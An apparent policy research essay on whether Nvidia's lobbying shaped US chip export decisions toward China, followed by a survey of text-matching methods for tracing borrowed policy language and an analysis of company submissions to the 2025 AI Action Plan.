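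Officials said they had allowed the sales as part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare earth magnets. American manufacturers needed the magnets, and China had restricted exports of them that spring, so this explanation passes a hoop test. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the administration was not trading chips for rare earths, then in July described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip in the same talks. The administration may have changed its position, or officials may have used the magnets to justify a decision they had made for other reasons. Dated records of the negotiations would help settle this.

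Competition from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, is another possible reason. Huawei had unveiled a rival computing system by then, so the timing fits, but the government's own estimate gave this argument only limited support. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, though he also warned that China was catching up quickly. If officials became more worried about Huawei over the next month, someone had persuaded them to read the same facts differently, as Huang was trying to do.

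Sacks and others may have agreed with Huang before he lobbied them. That July, Trump said he had once considered breaking up Nvidia, "before I learned the facts here". He said aides had told him how hard it would be for competitors to catch up. His account shows that his view of Nvidia changed and that his staff had a part in it, but not where the staff got their information.

Trump's advisers also disagreed. David Feith, who had been the National Security Council's senior director for technology, supported strict controls and was still arguing for them in his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Trump had dismissed him and several colleagues in early April 2025, in what news reports described as a dispute over loyalty. His departure may have made Huang's lobbying easier, although the administration still restricted the H20 days later.

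### Bargaining over the price

In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell chips in China if the government received 15 per cent of the revenue (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. For the H200, Trump first wanted 50 per cent of Nvidia's China sales, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), which covers Huang's sworn testimony. The final figure was 25 per cent.

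This is the most direct evidence of influence in the case. For the August deal, it comes from the official who made the decision, who had little reason to invent a concession. But Trump's opening demand may have been higher than what he would have insisted on if Huang had not bargained. If Trump asked for 50 per cent in the hope of getting 25, Huang changed nothing, even though the final figure was 25 percentage points below the first.

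The size of the payment also has little to do with national security, since a chip is just as useful to the Chinese armed forces whether Nvidia pays 15 per cent or 50. Huang may therefore have influenced how much Nvidia paid without affecting what China was allowed to buy.

The government's share of the revenue could itself have been a reason to allow the sales. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, faced questions under oath about the administration's expectation of a share. This explanation fits the July 2025 decision on the H20 poorly, because the administration agreed to allow those sales about a month before it announced the 15 per cent deal. It would fit only if officials had privately discussed a payment before agreeing. It fits the H200 decision better, because Trump raised the payment while that decision was still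 open.

The sums are small for a government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). If the 25 per cent charge applied to the full sale price, it would have raised $600 million. Trump may have cared more about being able to say he had made a good deal than about the revenue.

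### The H200 decision

By late 2025, permission to sell the H20 was worth little, because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying it. On 3 December Huang met Trump and discussed export controls. Later that day he told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Critics immediately accused him of endangering national security by allowing sales of Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

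Officials had already discussed whether to allow H200 sales before the meeting on 3 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Huang could still have prompted that discussion, because he had been lobbying for months.

Trump had also met Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the end of October. The report carried by AsiaOne mentions both the summit and Huang's lobbying without indicating which mattered more. It describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing, which supports the trade explanation. Yet Beijing later restricted imports of the H200, and in November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter mainland China. If Trump allowed the sales as a concession to Xi, it is odd that China took so little advantage of it. Nvidia wanted the sales more consistently than Beijing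 did, which makes Huang's lobbying a more plausible cause here than it was in July.

Much of the public debate has been about money. In October 2025, while Trump was deciding whether to allow sales of more advanced chips, someone from the White House asked Nvidia for $25 million towards his new ballroom, according to Novaknown. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named. The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) reported that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, had described this part of Huang's testimony earlier that week. At the Senate hearing, Warren listed the ballroom money alongside $1 million for Trump's inauguration and another $1 million for the Mar-a-Lago dinner, and suggested that these payments explained why the administration had not stopped the sales.

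Nvidia's payment for the ballroom is weak evidence of influence. It makes influence somewhat more likely, but companies that were not waiting for a decision on chip exports, such as Apple and Lockheed Martin, also gave, and Nvidia's dinner payment was followed by a ban. A message connecting the ballroom payment to the H200 would be much stronger evidence, but none has become public.

It is hard to know how much that absence means. Huang testified that he dealt mainly with Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He said he did not remember whether he had erased any of his texts with the two men. A House committee summary also found that his account and Teter's appeared to conflict on several issues (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). Huang's statements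 about his influence therefore need support from documents or other witnesses.

*What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026) proposes the better test of comparing how officials treated Nvidia with how they treated other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China. AMD, the obvious comparison, got the same 15 per cent deal in August 2025, and Trump said his H200 policy would apply to AMD as well. This counts against the idea that Trump was doing Huang a special favour. But Huang may have won a policy change that also benefited AMD, so the comparison can't rule out his influence on the policy.

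The details of the licences may be a better place to look for influence. In January 2026 the export bureau began reviewing H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, and Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He could have done so at Nvidia's request or because the president had already announced the policy. Gooding reports that Teter discussed Nvidia's efforts to negotiate the conditions with officials. If investigators obtain the drafts, they could see which conditions officials weakened after Nvidia objected.

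### The defence bill

In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required Nvidia and other chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The final bill, in December, left out the act. Warren, one of the act's sponsors, told the 2026 hearing that Huang "lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won". She had also criticised this lobbying in December 2025, according to a statement from her office on the Senate Banking Committee website.

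Huang met Republican senators on 3 December 2025, but news outlets were already reporting that day that negotiators planned to leave the act out, so the meeting probably came too late to matter. Brown quoted Republican Senator Mike Rounds calling it "a very healthy discussion to have", but Republican Senator John Kennedy skipped it and said that Huang was not an objective source on whether to sell chips to China.

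Nvidia's earlier lobbying might still have mattered. The company had publicly criticised the act by September, two months before news reports that the White House was urging Congress to reject it. That timing fits Nvidia having persuaded the White House, but officials who had just allowed H20 sales had their own reasons to oppose a law that could obstruct those sales. Nvidia was also defending existing policy, and defenders of existing policy usually win unless the administration is pushing for change. Here the administration was helping them, so the act could well have failed even if Nvidia had done nothing.

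Congress may yet adopt similar limits. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

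### A defeat at the height of Huang's access

In mid-November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use chips they could not buy. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their users. It also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This partly restored the approach of the Diffusion Rule, which had also tried to stop China from getting computing power through third countries.

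Huang had resigned as chief executive a few days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump wanted him back. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Trump called Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board. *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to Trump, the board had asked him for an assurance on national security. Huang got his job back within two weeks.

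Trump left the new controls in place although Huang's allies had lobbied against them for months, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026). The lobbying failed even though Huang had unusually good access to the president.

PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says Trump supported Huang because Trump had staked the country's economic growth on AI. That would be structural power rather than influence through lobbying. It helped Huang keep his job but did not get him the export policy he wanted.

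The rule does not prove that Nvidia lacked influence. If Huang's allies lobbied against it for months, officials must have been considering it for that long. The lobbying may have delayed the rule until November, when the Megaspeed revelations made further delay too embarrassing.

The other reason is that the rule came from outside the department where Huang had his best contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau, which is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, normally writes export rules itself. Policy went against Nvidia when other officials took over the drafting, as one would expect if Huang's access to Lutnick had been helping the company. Lutnick's account could help test this.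 The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for him in case he failed to appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Which explanations survive

An explanation that fits one decision may not fit another. The table shows how well each explanation, taken alone, fits the four main decisions on China.

| Explanation | H20 block, April 2025 | H20 reversal, July 2025 | H200 approval, December 2025 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
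|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's advocacy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade talks with China | Yes | Yes | Partly | Possibly |
| Competition from Huawei | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Advisers who agreed with Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government revenue | No | Only if discussed before August | Yes | No |

Huang's lobbying can't fully explain the four decisions, because he lobbied before all of them and lost two. Some other factor must explain the difference, though his lobbying may still have contributed to the two decisions that went his way.

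Trade talks seem to explain the policy changes best, but partly because they can explain almost any change. Loosening controls can be a concession to China, and tightening them can be a way to gain leverage. The administration issued the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi, so even that rule could pass as a bargaining move. To test the trade explanation, a researcher would have to say in advance which way policy should move before a given round of talks.

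The H20 reversal most likely had several causes. Trade talks gave Trump an occasion to allow the sales, and Huang and sympathetic advisers gave him a reason to think the sales would help the United States. The public evidence can't show whether he would have allowed them without Huang. Huang's influence on the H200 decision is more likely, because he was asking to sell a better chip than the H20 and Beijing showed less interest in getting it, though no memo or draft confirms his influence. There is also no conclusive evidence that the government made these two decisions entirely on its own, and the officials who claimed this about the H20 contradicted themselves.

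### Why "the industry" is the wrong thing to study

If a researcher counts a decision as a success for the AI industry whenever it suits Nvidia or Anthropic, the industry wins all seven decisions in the first table. Counted separately, Nvidia wins four and Anthropic three, about what one would expect if each decision were a coin toss. The industry's perfect record comes entirely from counting two opponents as one side. Grouping them can also hide influence, because a study of the industry's total effort would miss any counteractive lobbying between the two.

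The companies disagree about export policy itself, not only about tactics. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling H200-class chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Microsoft and Amazon, both Nvidia customers, also sided against Nvidia by supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers like them priority over Chinese ones.

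A researcher needs to record what each company wanted from each decision before officials made it. Labels such as "for" and "against" export controls are too vague. For example, on the day he met Trump about selling chips to China, Huang told reporters that Nvidia supported export controls.

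## How can comparing texts reveal borrowed policy language?

A written request records what a company wanted in its own words, usually with a date. If similar words later appear in a policy, officials may have taken them from the company. The simplest methods for finding such similarities detect only copied wording, while more elaborate ones can detect the same idea in different words but produce more false matches.

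### Counting shared word sequences

The simplest method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and counts those that appear in both. In an invented example, a company's filing reads, "Cloud providers should report any foreign customer that rents more than 1,000 advanced chips." The later policy reads, "Cloud providers must report any foreign customer that rents more than 5,000 advanced chips."

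Each sentence has 14 words and therefore ten five-word sequences. The sentences share a run of eight words, from "report" to "than", which contains four sequences:

1. report any foreign customer that
2. any foreign customer that rents
3. foreign customer that rents more
4. customer that rents more than

A common overlap score, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts. Here there are 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 distinct sequences, so the score is 4/16, or 25 per cent.

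The policy could instead read, "Data centre operators must tell the government when anyone abroad leases over a thousand high-end processors." The company would then get everything it asked for, including the threshold of 1,000 chips, which the other version raised to 5,000. But the filing and the policy would have no words in common, so the score would be zero.

Stock phrases cause the opposite error. Suppose a filing says, "Export controls protect the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States," and a policy says, "Port inspections protect the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States." The sentences are about different subjects, but they share eight of their 12 distinct sequences, a score of 67 per cent. A researcher who ranked the three pairs by score would put this irrelevant pair first and the pair showing the company's complete success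 last.

### Allowing for small changes

Local alignment finds the stretches of two texts that match best, even if someone has edited a few words. The usual method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, was designed to compare genetic sequences. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) applied it to bills in Congress. In that version, each matching character adds two points and each mismatched character subtracts one. A gap, where one text has characters that the other lacks, subtracts five points plus half a point per character. The running score can't fall below zero, so unrelated text before or after a match doesn't lower the match's score.

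In the invented chip sentences, changing "should" to "must" lowers the score by seven points, and changing 1,000 to 5,000 lowers it by one. The characters around both changes match, so the alignment continues through them and covers the whole sentence, scoring about 160 points in total. Local alignment is therefore better than counting sequences at finding text that officials copied and then edited. It still misses the paraphrase, and the fivefold change in the threshold hardly affects the score.

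### Comparing vocabulary and meaning

Weighted word overlap ignores word order and gives more weight to rare words. In its standard form, TF-IDF, a word's weight is its count in a document multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, log(N/n) is 0.22 for a word found in 800 of them and 4.6 for a word found in ten. One shared use of "distillation" might therefore count about 20 times as much as one shared use of "national".

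This weighting reduces the problem of stock phrases, but the method ignores word order, so "Controls should cover chips but not models" and "Controls should cover models but not chips" would get a perfect similarity score. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, used weighted words to measure how strongly AI policies emphasise goals such as national security. The method is better suited to that purpose than to finding borrowed language, because any two documents about chip exports will share much of their vocabulary.

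Sentence embeddings can catch paraphrases. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing these lists would probably match the two versions of the 1,000-chip rule. But embeddings often capture a sentence's topic better than its stance, so a demand for a licence requirement and a demand for no such requirement may get very similar lists.

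In *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2024) compared position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with speeches and amendments by members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They had no verified list of which MEPs agreed with which groups, so they checked whether the pairs with similar texts also tended to retweet or meet each other. Their best method predicted these links better than simple baselines did. But people retweet and meet those they already agree with, so the check is evidence that the method finds agreement, not that it finds influence.

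Finally, a language model can judge whether a provision grants a request. Suresh and colleagues had a model rewrite each amendment as a sentence a lobby group might have written to request it. The model correctly described changing "shall" to "should" as turning a duty into a recommendation. But when an amendment added or deleted a whole article, the model tended to make things up, so the researchers excluded those amendments.

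*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers 42.3 million public comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 American agencies. It used embeddings to find possible matches between comments and provisions, a smaller model to narrow them down, and a language model to judge those that remained. Agencies directly took up the wording of 11 per cent of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and 26 per cent of those matched to provisions that were new in the final rule.

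These figures leave out comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged or dropped, so they are not success rates for commenters. Where the researchers could compare a proposal with its final rule, agencies had modified only about 8 per cent of the proposed provisions. The labels also contain errors. When people checked a sample by hand, they confirmed 80 per cent of the cases the model had labelled as direct uptake. At that error rate, the 11 and 26 per cent would fall to about 9 and 21, before adding any cases the model missed.

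Carvão and colleagues warn that answers from commercial language models vary with the model and the prompt. A researcher should therefore settle the prompt before seeing the results, try more than one model and check a random sample by hand.

### Bills copied from other bills

Wilkerson and colleagues wanted to know where the content of American laws comes from. They split every published version of the 11,081 bills introduced in Congress in 2009 and 2010 into sections and searched the sections for matching text. They also read 3,400 matched passages and marked those that shared a policy idea, to learn which alignment scores were meaningful.

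With a threshold of 1,046 points, the method caught 97 per cent of the shared ideas, but only 65 per cent of the passages it flagged contained a shared idea. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, such as clauses that set up a commission or require a report. The researchers improved their boilerplate filter before running the full analysis.

Researchers who compared the texts found that 312 of the 432 substantive sections of the 2010 health care law known as Obamacare matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, which the final votes don't show because every Republican in Congress opposed the law.

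One match concerned breaks for breastfeeding mothers at work, and Representative Carolyn Maloney's website confirmed that the provision came from her bill. The match showed where to look for evidence, but Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that without separate records like this one, text reuse "cannot establish causality".

Interest groups also write model bills for state legislators to introduce. USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly one million bills with known models. Each bill's score depended on the longest passage it shared with a model and on how many strings of at least five words, and of at least ten, the two had in common. Counting only bills that scored 80 or more out of 100, the reporters found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied. More than 2,100 of them became law.

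That is about one in five, but it doesn't show that copying helped, because the reporters did not compare it with the success rate of similar bills that legislators wrote themselves. The count also leaves out bills that took an idea from a model bill but reworded it.

The evidence of where the words came from is very strong, though, and sometimes more reliable than the sponsors' own accounts. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Twenty did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill, and five insisted that it was their own work despite several nearly identical passages. In Wisconsin, reporters had an email in which the Assembly speaker's office sent legislative staff a model bill on campus speech and asked them to draft it "as stated". The email is conclusive evidence that the text came from the model, but it does not show whether the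 speaker would have introduced a similar bill without it.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who studies these groups, told the reporters that new legislators may know they are pro-business without knowing what that means for particular bills. In that case, a model bill changes the details of their proposals more than the direction.

### Amendments to EU data protection law

In 2013 a German project called LobbyPlag compared lobbyists' papers with the amendments that MEPs proposed to a new data protection law. It found 64 passages identical to lobbyists' text, according to The Daily Dot. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported that 19 MEPs had proposed amendments copied from industry. Malcolm Harbour, a British Conservative, had proposed the most, with 14.

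The denominator greatly affects how serious this looks. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* reported lobby content in 25.45 per cent of Harbour's amendments, which implies that he proposed 55. But *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments* (Horten, 2013) reported that MEPs proposed 3,133 amendments in all. The 64 identical passages would be about 2 per cent of that total, though the two counts may not cover the same amendments.

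MEPs also copied from privacy groups. In *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (2013), Horten noted a "striking number" of amendments based on lobbying by non-governmental organisations and argued that automated lists miss the politics behind an amendment. If MEPs copied from whichever side they already agreed with, the copying shows how they worked and who supplied the wording, but not why they held their views.

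Hastings (2013) reports in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* that Harbour said he had consulted widely and proposed the amendments he thought would most improve the law. LobbyPlag's founder, Marco Maas, said that another MEP had no idea where his wording had come from when asked. The second answer is more worrying because an MEP who can't remember the source of a change is less likely to have reached it independently.

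A proposed amendment also may not become law. A committee adopted some of the copied text in its opinion, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. But the American Chamber of Commerce had asked for lower fines, and the law the EU adopted in 2016 raised the maximum from the proposed 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover to 4 per cent.

### OpenAI's paper on the AI Act

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023) obtained it through information requests and made it public the following June in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The table compares the paper's main requests with the version of the act that the European Parliament approved that month.

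| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Did not treat them as inherently high-risk, but gave developers of "foundation models" a separate set of duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make systems high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work | Left the amendment out |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Exempted systems that have no material effect on decisions or only assist them |
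| Let developers make safety updates quickly, without a long official assessment first | Perrigo reports no result |

A policy adviser at a digital rights group told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for," which is largely right about the first three requests. But the new duties, which included assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material, were not among the paper's reported requests, although OpenAI later said it supported the separate category for foundation models. The Parliament's text preceded the final act, which the EU adopted in 2024. That act kept an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions and imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models.

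Text matching would have been little help here because OpenAI mostly wanted officials to remove or narrow provisions. A deleted amendment leaves no wording in the final text to match. A researcher has to compare successive drafts and check whether each deletion corresponds to a request.

OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive. OpenAI sent it to officials at the European Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, but the June 2023 text was the Parliament's. Six months after the paper, the MEPs leading the work on the act still proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose systems, so the Parliament would have heard much the same argument without OpenAI's paper.

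The case is better evidence of OpenAI's preferences than of its influence. The company was publicly calling for AI regulation while privately asking for lighter rules for its own products. The paper records those requests before officials decided on them, which makes it the kind of dated, specific statement needed to study influence.

### How to make a match more informative

The first safeguard is to discount common phrases. Wilkerson and colleagues ignored any ten-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in their collection, because text that common was unlikely to contain a particular policy idea. For AI policy, the collection should include government documents on other technologies, so that the filter can identify standard official language.

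The second is a placebo comparison with documents from before the lobbying. Suppose a company's filing contains 40 requests and a later policy grants 12 of them. The researcher then checks the filing against a government strategy published before the company first raised any of the requests, and finds nine of them already there. If those nine are among the 12, only three of the granted requests were missing from the earlier strategy. The company did not introduce the other nine, though it may have kept them on the agenda.

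Researchers also need the date of every version. Wilkerson and colleagues point out that the bill that becomes law may have influenced the other bills, since most bills are public for months before they pass. Likewise, if a company copied its wording from a draft rule and the researcher has only the final rule, the company will appear to be the source.

Even with the right dates, both texts may come from an earlier document. The health care law's requirement to buy insurance had appeared in Republican bills in 1993, and Mitt Romney traced the idea through Newt Gingrich to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A search of only 2009 and 2010 bills could not find these earlier sources. Researchers can look for an unknown common source by searching for passages that recur across many documents. The Center for Public Integrity built a separate tool to look for common language in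 about 60,000 bills, according to the Online Journalism Awards.

The last safeguard is to count the requests that officials did not adopt. In the invented filing, officials left out 28 of the 40 requests, which readers would not learn from a list of the 12 they adopted. Counting adopted and rejected requests from rival companies, campaign groups and universities would show whether 12 out of 40 is unusual.

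Even this comparison can make companies look more influential than they are. In a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) compared submissions to a 2020 EU consultation with the AI Act and found that ideas about oversight and administrative duties were more visible in the law than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake suggests this is because laws need enforceable obligations. A submission from a company whose lawyers write in terms of such obligations will therefore match the final text more closely than one from a campaign group that writes about justice, even if officials ignore both.

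### Why security policy is hard to compare

Text comparison works best when drafts, requests and final texts are all public, as they were for most of the bills above. For national security policy, at least one of these is often not public. The drafts may be classified, and American agencies can usually withhold even unclassified ones for 25 years under a privilege that protects internal deliberation. Without drafts, a researcher can't tell whether a phrase was in the policy before the company asked for it. The 2025 AI Action Plan is a partial exception, because the White House published the submissions it received.

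Companies often make their most important requests in person. OpenAI's staff met Commission officials in June 2022, three months before sending their paper. Public knowledge of the discussion comes from the Commission's record and an unnamed Commission source who spoke to Perrigo. The record describes a general worry about too many systems being classed as high-risk, and the source said that OpenAI's staff did not say what kind of regulation they wanted. Neither account includes proposed wording that a researcher could compare with the act. Jensen Huang's requests to President Trump about chip sales left even less text, since the two men communicated mostly through meetings, calls and messages. A researcher searching Nvidia's public filings would miss these requests and might wrongly conclude that the company had asked for little.

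The final texts are often short, which makes the scores unreliable. A single eight-word stock phrase would account for 15 per cent of the five-word sequences in a 30-word announcement, but 0.04 per cent of those in a 10,000-word strategy. Local alignment can miss copying in short texts. Reaching Wilkerson and colleagues' threshold of 1,046 points takes at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 90 words, so the method would not flag a policy that consisted entirely of one sentence copied from a company.

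In a short text, an unusual detail can be better evidence of borrowing than a long match. Many export controls depend on a technical threshold, and a company that proposes a particular number may influence the policy more than one that supplies a page of prose. If a rule adopts an odd figure, an unusual definition or a mistake that had appeared only in a company's filing, officials are unlikely to have come up with it independently. A round number such as 1,000 is much weaker evidence because officials could easily have chosen it themselves.

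## Did company submissions shape the 2025 AI Action Plan?

The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's national AI strategy. Before writing it, the White House asked the public what it should contain, and later published the responses. Researchers can compare what rival companies requested with what the government decided. Most of the companies' successful security requests repeated ideas that officials already held or that people outside the industry also proposed. The most likely exception is the plan's approach to testing AI models.

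### The public record

On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House took comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them on 24 April. It released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July.

This record is unusually good for testing influence because companies, universities, campaigners and think tanks all answered the same question in the same few weeks, and the requests officials ignored are as easy to find as those they granted.

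The main gap in the evidence is the 130 days between the end of the comment period and the plan. The White House published no drafts or visitor logs, and executives could make their case in person, as Jensen Huang did over chip sales. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter, but no public document shows which submissions he used.

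The plan's 30 footnotes refer only to laws, executive orders, official speeches and other government documents, so they don't show whether company submissions shaped it. Officials could still have copied from the submissions, because those from OpenAI and others included an identical sentence allowing the government to reuse their contents "without attribution".

The government had also stated its goals before anyone commented. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, said the plan was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI and spare private companies unnecessary burdens. Companies that asked for lighter regulation were therefore requesting what officials had already said they wanted.

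### What researchers found in the comments

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that sent its own submission, used AI to turn the comments into a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reported that 93 per cent of the comments came from individuals. Most of those were very short and hostile to AI, and about 95 per cent concerned copyright. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations. *AI in every home*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, put the number of organisations at about 755.

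The plan contains just over 90 actions, and commenters made about 53 times as many recommendations. Officials could have written the plan without reading any comments and still matched many of those recommendations, so a match alone doesn't show that a company's request shaped the plan.

IFP's database also shows that, compared with other organisations, frontier model developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Think tanks concentrated on security and export controls. Most of the 194 recommendations on export controls called for stronger or more effective controls.

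Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and had a language model classify all 10,068. The model assigned each submission up to two of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". The researchers discarded 485 submissions as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

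The study found that companies had different priorities. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while IBM and Microsoft put more emphasis on trust and documentation. Anthropic was unusual in stressing safety. Companies mostly wanted a single federal framework instead of differing state laws, while campaign groups tended to welcome state experiments. The study appeared a month before the plan, so knowledge of the outcome can't have affected how the researchers described each position.

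However, the "civil society" category included trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, so it is a poor stand-in for the public interest. The researchers also told the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American AI leadership in international competition. The executive order had just called for such leadership, so a commenter could get the label just by repeating the order. Two models agreed on about 85 per cent of the outlooks in an early check, but both could have made the same mistakes.

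Unlike the two studies above, *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished plan. It used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and concluded that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gives less space to individuals' worries about how AI affects their lives.

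Overlap in topics is at best a loose form of preference attainment, because a company that wants tighter export controls and one that wants to abolish them both write about export controls. The January executive order had also already asked for a plan about competitiveness and security. Applying the same method to that order, as a placebo comparison, would show how much of the resemblance was there before anyone commented.

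Copyright shows how a topic's absence from the plan can mislead. The plan never mentions copyright, although most individuals wrote about it, and IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* shows that OpenAI and Google also had views on it. OpenAI wanted the government to defend the use of copyrighted works in training, so the omission disappointed both sides. But Trump sided with the companies in his own remarks. *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, by Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, quotes him as saying that paying for every article or book was "not doable".

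Businesses supplied less evidence than others in the AI consultations that Tran and colleagues studied, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies therefore don't seem to have had the advantage that giving officials the most evidence might bring. The sample excludes attachments shorter than two pages, which removed most individuals.

Anthropic reported in its submission that, according to the company's own tests, its newest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Few others could have supplied that information, and it might have mattered more to a security official than dozens of academic citations.

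### Eight security requests

The first table lists the requests of OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and Google alongside those of a think tank, IFP (2025). A dash means that an entry is missing, not that the organisation had no view.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Keep strict controls and perhaps add more chips and chip-making components | Add Nvidia's H20 chip | Balanced controls | Better controls |
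| Chip sales to other countries | Keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, but end country caps and move more countries to the top tier | Keep the rule and let fewer chips through without review | Reduce the burden on American cloud companies | – |
| Chip smuggling | Develop security features in hardware | Fund enforcement and require agreements with high-risk countries | – | More enforcement capacity and research on secure chips |
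| Government testing of models | Voluntary testing through a single office | Keep the AI Safety Institute, and require tests if there is evidence of critical risks | No regulatory checkpoints on model development | Fast testing for security risks |
| Security of AI labs | Share classified threat intelligence | Share intelligence and set security standards for computing clusters | – | Make security a condition of federal help |
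| Energy for data centres | Zones with faster permits | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, partly on federal land | Faster permits and better transmission | Zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, partly on federal land |
| Federal use of AI | Faster security approval and custom models for security agencies | AI help wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Easier procurement | – |
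| State AI laws | Exempt companies that join voluntary testing from some state laws | – | Override state laws on frontier models | – |

The second table shows what the plan did about each issue and what the government had done before the submissions arrived.

| Issue | Action Plan, July 2025 | Before the submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Strong controls in general and new ones on parts of chip-making machines, but no mention of the H20 | Controls on advanced chips since 2022 |
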